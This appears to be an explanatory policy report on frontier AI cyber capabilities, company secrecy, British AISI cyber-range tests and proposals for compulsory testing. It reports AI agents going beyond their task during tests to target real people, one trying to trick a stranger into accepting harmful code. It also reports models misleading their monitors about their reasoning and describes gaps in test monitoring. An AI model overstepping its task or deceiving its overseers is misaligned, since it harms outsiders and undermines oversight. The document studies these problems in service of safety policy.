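Anthropic profits from its models, which gives it a reason to play down their dangers. It may also gain from exaggerating them, since a model too dangerous to sell sounds powerful. Public evidence gathered by Epoch AI supports Anthropic's claims about exploits, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that the largest technology and security companies would be unlikely to have joined the defence programme if the danger were invented. Understatement is harder for outsiders to check than exaggeration, because they can examine a danger that a company announces but may never hear of one it has decided is minor.

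Insiders can also overlook the same danger. Anthropic's written policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, because the policy's thresholds mainly covered other dangers, such as biological weapons. Mowshowitz finds this alarming because the company already knew about the model when it revised the policy in February. Staff noticed the danger anyway and acted on it, but another company, or Anthropic under more pressure, might have taken the absence of a threshold as permission to sell the model.

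A software fault limited how much text certain models could handle in Anthropic's research tests, which could have made them look less capable than they were. Anthropic reran the affected tests, and its conclusions did not change. The company also used its own models to question Mythos Preview and grade its behaviour. It saw no sign that these models favoured Mythos Preview, but models with similar training could overlook the same things.

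Secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting such errors. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote publicly that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview. Readers who took the statement as a guide to what AI could do that month had no way of knowing that it described an out-of-date model.

Outside review does not fully solve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state that Anthropic had requested the cuts.

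In April, Anthropic attributed its faster progress to human research rather than to help from AI, but it could not publish the details that most directly supported this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The two conclusions may be compatible, because METR's covers a longer period and later models, but outsiders would need the evidence behind both to judge.

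Anthropic could not yet safely describe some software flaws, so it published cryptographic fingerprints of several reports on them. Each fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the report's text. Anthropic will release each report once the maintainers have had time to repair the flaw, and readers can then check the report against its code. A match proves that the company had written the report by the time it published the code, but does not reveal which findings it left out.

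### Warnings from employees

Staff who disagree with their company's judgement can give outsiders some idea of what it has not published. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reports the fears of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It says many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Sources also described models that gave misleading accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them, and some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

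OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It also said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to a recent delay in pretraining. Neither company disputed in its reply that the newest models are hard to control.

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people may not represent the thousands who work at these companies. But their account rests on more than one person's word, unlike Curveball's story about Iraqi laboratories. Parts of it also match what the companies had published, including the break-ins during testing and Anthropic's evidence that a model's notes can omit its reasoning. The claim that nobody can make the newest models safe is much harder to assess, because the models and most of the test results remain secret.

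Employees who speak up may lose their jobs, and the law protects only some of them. American whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, but a company can train a dangerous model without breaking any law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company who have the power to act.

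The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An ordinary engineer could easily be the first to notice that a model has been searching for passwords, but would have to rely on other laws or persuade a colleague in a safety role to report it. The act also does not protect conversations with journalists.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. A monthly deadline would have made it harder for Babcock & Wilcox to leave Bert Dunn's memo about the emergency pumps unanswered, though it would not have required the company to agree with him.

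## British government tests of AI hacking ability

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities, often before release. The government set it up in November 2023, and ten other countries now have similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

Anthropic could track Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability throughout training. AISI evaluates models mainly from outside, by giving them tasks and recording what they do. Developers give it more access than most outsiders get, letting it test unreleased models with some of the protections against misuse switched off.

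### From questions to simulated networks

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how AISI has made its hacking tests steadily harder since 2023. AISI began by questioning chatbots, which mainly tests what a model knows, and then added hacking puzzles, which test one skill at a time. In 2024 the best models could barely solve the beginners' puzzles. No model solved an expert-level puzzle until April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

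A real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across several computers. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

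The average number of steps completed is more useful for early warning than the number of finished attacks. Every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero on finished attacks, so the first sign of progress would have been a model that could take over the whole network. The step count showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack.

The number of finished attacks is also a noisy measure when there are only ten attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack 6 times, compared with 3 for the first version, but that difference could easily be luck. The later version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

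The Last Ones was easy in important ways, because the network had weak defences, nobody was monitoring it, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not be used to tell the strongest models apart.

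### Why tests must exceed current ability

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a mathematical reason for building tests that no model can yet pass. They arrange all tests on a single scale of danger. Testers estimate a model's true level as the level of the hardest test it passes. The model fails every test above its true level and may fail some below it, so the estimate is often too low and never too high.

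Suppose a model has gone past a danger threshold by a distance *d*. Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level can reveal this, because passing an easier test proves nothing about the threshold and the model fails all the harder ones. Let *r* be the test sensitivity, which is the rate at which tests in that stretch detect the ability, per unit of distance. If we divide the stretch into *n* thin slices, the tests in each slice have a chance of about *r* × *d*/*n* of revealing the problem. The chance that none of them does is

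(1 − *r* × *d*/*n*)^*n* ≈ exp(−*r* × *d*)

when *n* is large, so the chance of noticing that the model has crossed the threshold is

1 − exp(−*r* × *d*)

This is the simplest case, with the same sensitivity all along the stretch. Bova and colleagues also allow it to vary.

| Distance past the threshold (*d*) | Chance of noticing with *r* = 2 | Chance of noticing with *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 22% |
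| 1 | 86% | 39% |
| 2 | 98% | 63% |

Testers have a 95% chance of noticing that a model has passed the threshold once it is about 3/*r* units past it, which is 1.5 units with the more sensitive tests and 6 with the less sensitive ones. If models advance by one unit a year, the testers would be 18 months late with the more sensitive tests and six years late with the less sensitive ones.

If nobody has built a test above the threshold, *r* is zero there, and so is the chance of noticing that a model has passed the threshold, however far past it the model goes. Tests like AISI's ranges take months to build, so testers have to start building them while every model would still fail. But a test that all models fail doesn't show how fast they are improving. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between much harder tests and tests close to what the best models can already do.

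A single scale cannot fully describe real abilities, as Mythos Preview's uneven hacking skills showed. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate. The percentages in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured *r* for AISI's ranges.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, called Zero Energy. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in The Last Ones, but did not do so in Zero Energy.

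On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
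| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared the five hours the model took to pass the test with the five months humans took to build it.

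The model succeeded twelve times in a row, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, according to the formula used for drug trials with no adverse events. Even that rate would matter little to an attacker, because another attempt costs only $168.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for "a lot longer", as Constantin reports. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI also saw both models carry out original security research, which no model had done in its ranges before.

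GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved Zero Energy, while the two later models always did. A range of intermediate difficulty might have given earlier warning of this jump, as Bova and colleagues' advice implies. Partial credit could also have helped, but a range with no planned route has no ready-made list of steps to count. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the real improvement may have been less abrupt.

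OpenAI had already warned in August that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI believes its results support the rating.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November. Four days may be enough to confirm a danger the developer already suspects, but would be far too few to prepare new protections if the test had revealed the danger for the first time. OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter protections and extra vetting for people who want fuller access to its hacking skills.

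### What the range left out

AISI switched off the protections that OpenAI applies to the public version of the model. The results therefore show what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or got around its protections. An ordinary customer would get much less help with hacking.

Zero Energy also had no staff to notice an intruder and respond, although it ran automated security software. Defenders would have tested the model's ability to avoid detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another outside tester, Irregular, the model scored 52% on this skill, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had improved at other hacking tasks. The median attack lasted 15 hours or more, so an alert security team might well have stopped the model.

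Irregular and AISI used different targets, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but Zero Energy was not as secure as it could have been. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons and the software lacked recent security updates.

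A configuration mistake by AISI had a larger effect. It gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively started partway inside the network, even though they had no login details. The next version of the range will test breaking in and moving around inside separately. Until then, Zero Energy is better evidence of what these models can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one.

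The simulated network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. That is true of this simulated network, but the same models might do worse on a network with people defending it.

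### The months before other models catch up

The NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC warned against reading the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British organisations, especially those that do not meet its basic security standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if someone responds in time.

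The NCSC told organisations that any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It advised them to disconnect anything that does not need to be on the internet, and to fix flaws in the rest within hours instead of days.

OpenAI can restrict its own models, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its protections. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, partly because AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 roughly matched the best models of four months earlier on 70 narrow hacking tasks. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach hacking ability comparable to the leading models' during 2027. Four to six months after GPT-6.2 Astra's system card would be between mid-March and mid-May. The delay could be longer for attacks on whole networks, which require sustained work.

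A few months is enough time to disconnect a neglected server, but may not be enough for a hospital or council to replace old systems that nobody can update. AISI may also run short of time. If its next range also takes five months to build, open-weight models may be able to solve Zero Energy by then.

Actual attacks are harder to measure than ability. Martin (2026) reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By December, Geo News had listed recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but it did not report how much the AI contributed to any of them.

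### Tests that reached real people

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge by AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own. In 10 of the runs, in July 2026, agents went beyond their task and targeted real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick a stranger into accepting harmful code, and the stranger refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

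The agents already had internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed system. AISI had given them access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, and had also switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models. Although it exists to track growing AI abilities, it admits that it did not reconsider this judgment quickly enough as models improved.

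Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is about 21% of the 43 runs with that model. This rate probably overstates how often a fresh run would go wrong, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online.

The misbehaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff then shut down every run within an hour. Detection took three days because nobody had built monitoring to watch the tests as they ran.

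AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, and new monitoring can block forbidden actions during a run. Test designers must assume that an agent may exceed its instructions, and check that it can complete the task by the intended route. The models had no internet access when AISI ran Zero Energy in November.

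These changes make the tests safer but probably less sensitive, because a real attacker would have internet access. The pause also kept AISI from running its riskiest tests for about two months, in a year when AI hacking ability was rising fast. Both the changes and the pause seem justified despite these drawbacks. Other testers had the same problem. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer.

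### What gives outsiders access

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on agreements such as those that Microsoft, Google and xAI made with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes the company's agreements as joint work on testing models and their protections. Governments also have stronger ways to pressure developers, but these do not all provide the same kind of access.

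| Basis | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements | Tests before release, sometimes with protections off | The company can withdraw |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Power to evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines | May not cover models used only for research |
| US export controls, used in June 2026 | Power to force a model off the market | No right to examine the model |
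| Outside auditors, due by the end of 2026 | Possible access to company records and staff | The company hires the auditor |

Voluntary access has worked well when companies cooperate. OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased model without its usual protections. If a law merely required companies to permit "testing", a company could resist this kind of access for months. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's access to unreleased models has been under threat. A company is also most likely to refuse access when it expects a bad result.

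The United States has combined voluntary testing with coercion. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The withdrawal gave other companies a strong reason to volunteer. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the resulting system as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

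In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Thirty days would be enough to run a model through a range like Zero Energy many times, but not to build a new range if the model was too good for the existing ones.

The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers a company's internal tests, even though agents have attacked outside systems during them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission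 planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over such incidents. Those investigations could settle how far the exemption goes.

Auditors could see things that AISI normally cannot, such as training records and staff reports. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are settled. The commitment is also voluntary, and the companies may have the kind of influence over their auditors that Brundage and colleagues described.

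### Whether testing should be compulsory

Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that these models may have new, poorly understood abilities, and that governments have expertise and secret information that companies lack. Microsoft also wants legislatures to authorize governments in advance to act, starting with demanding information and then, if necessary, limiting computing power.

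The argument for legislating in advance is convincing because no legislature could create new powers in the four days between the end of AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra and the publication of the model's system card. A legal duty would also cover a developer that refused to cooperate, which is where voluntary agreements fail.

Microsoft develops AI models itself, and a rule that covered only the strongest models might fall more heavily on its rivals. It also wants governments to build on standards that the industry is already developing, which would give large companies considerable influence over the tests. These interests are reasons to examine the details of the proposal, but they do not make its main argument wrong.

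AISI itself has not asked for compulsion. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes to develop good practice with companies, which could later inform formal standards. AISI relies on companies' goodwill, so it has an obvious reason to take this position. But compulsion would do harm if companies responded by disclosing only what the law requires. A law could reduce that risk by specifying the access AISI already gets, including access to versions of models with the protections off.

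A test before release may also come too late because, as AISI notes, risks now appear while companies are still developing their models. Microsoft's proposed test would never apply to a model that a company kept for internal use. To cover such models, the law would have to require testing before a company's own staff used them widely, which would be more intrusive and harder to enforce.

National laws also don't cover developers abroad. If foreign open-weight models reach the same ability within six months, a British or American rule can delay the danger by only about that long. The delay is useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems, but they might do this faster with the new model, so a long test could slow the people it is meant to protect. Giving approved defenders access during the test would avoid much of this problem.

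The most practical objection is that governments may not have enough testers. AISI needed five months to build a range that lasted for only one round of tests, and the July incident had already stopped its riskiest work for about two months. A law would have to specify what happens to new models during such a pause. If it approved models automatically after a deadline, as the law did for drugs when Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide, models would have been released untested while AISI repaired its systems. If it required testing before release, every new model would have been held up until the repairs were finished.
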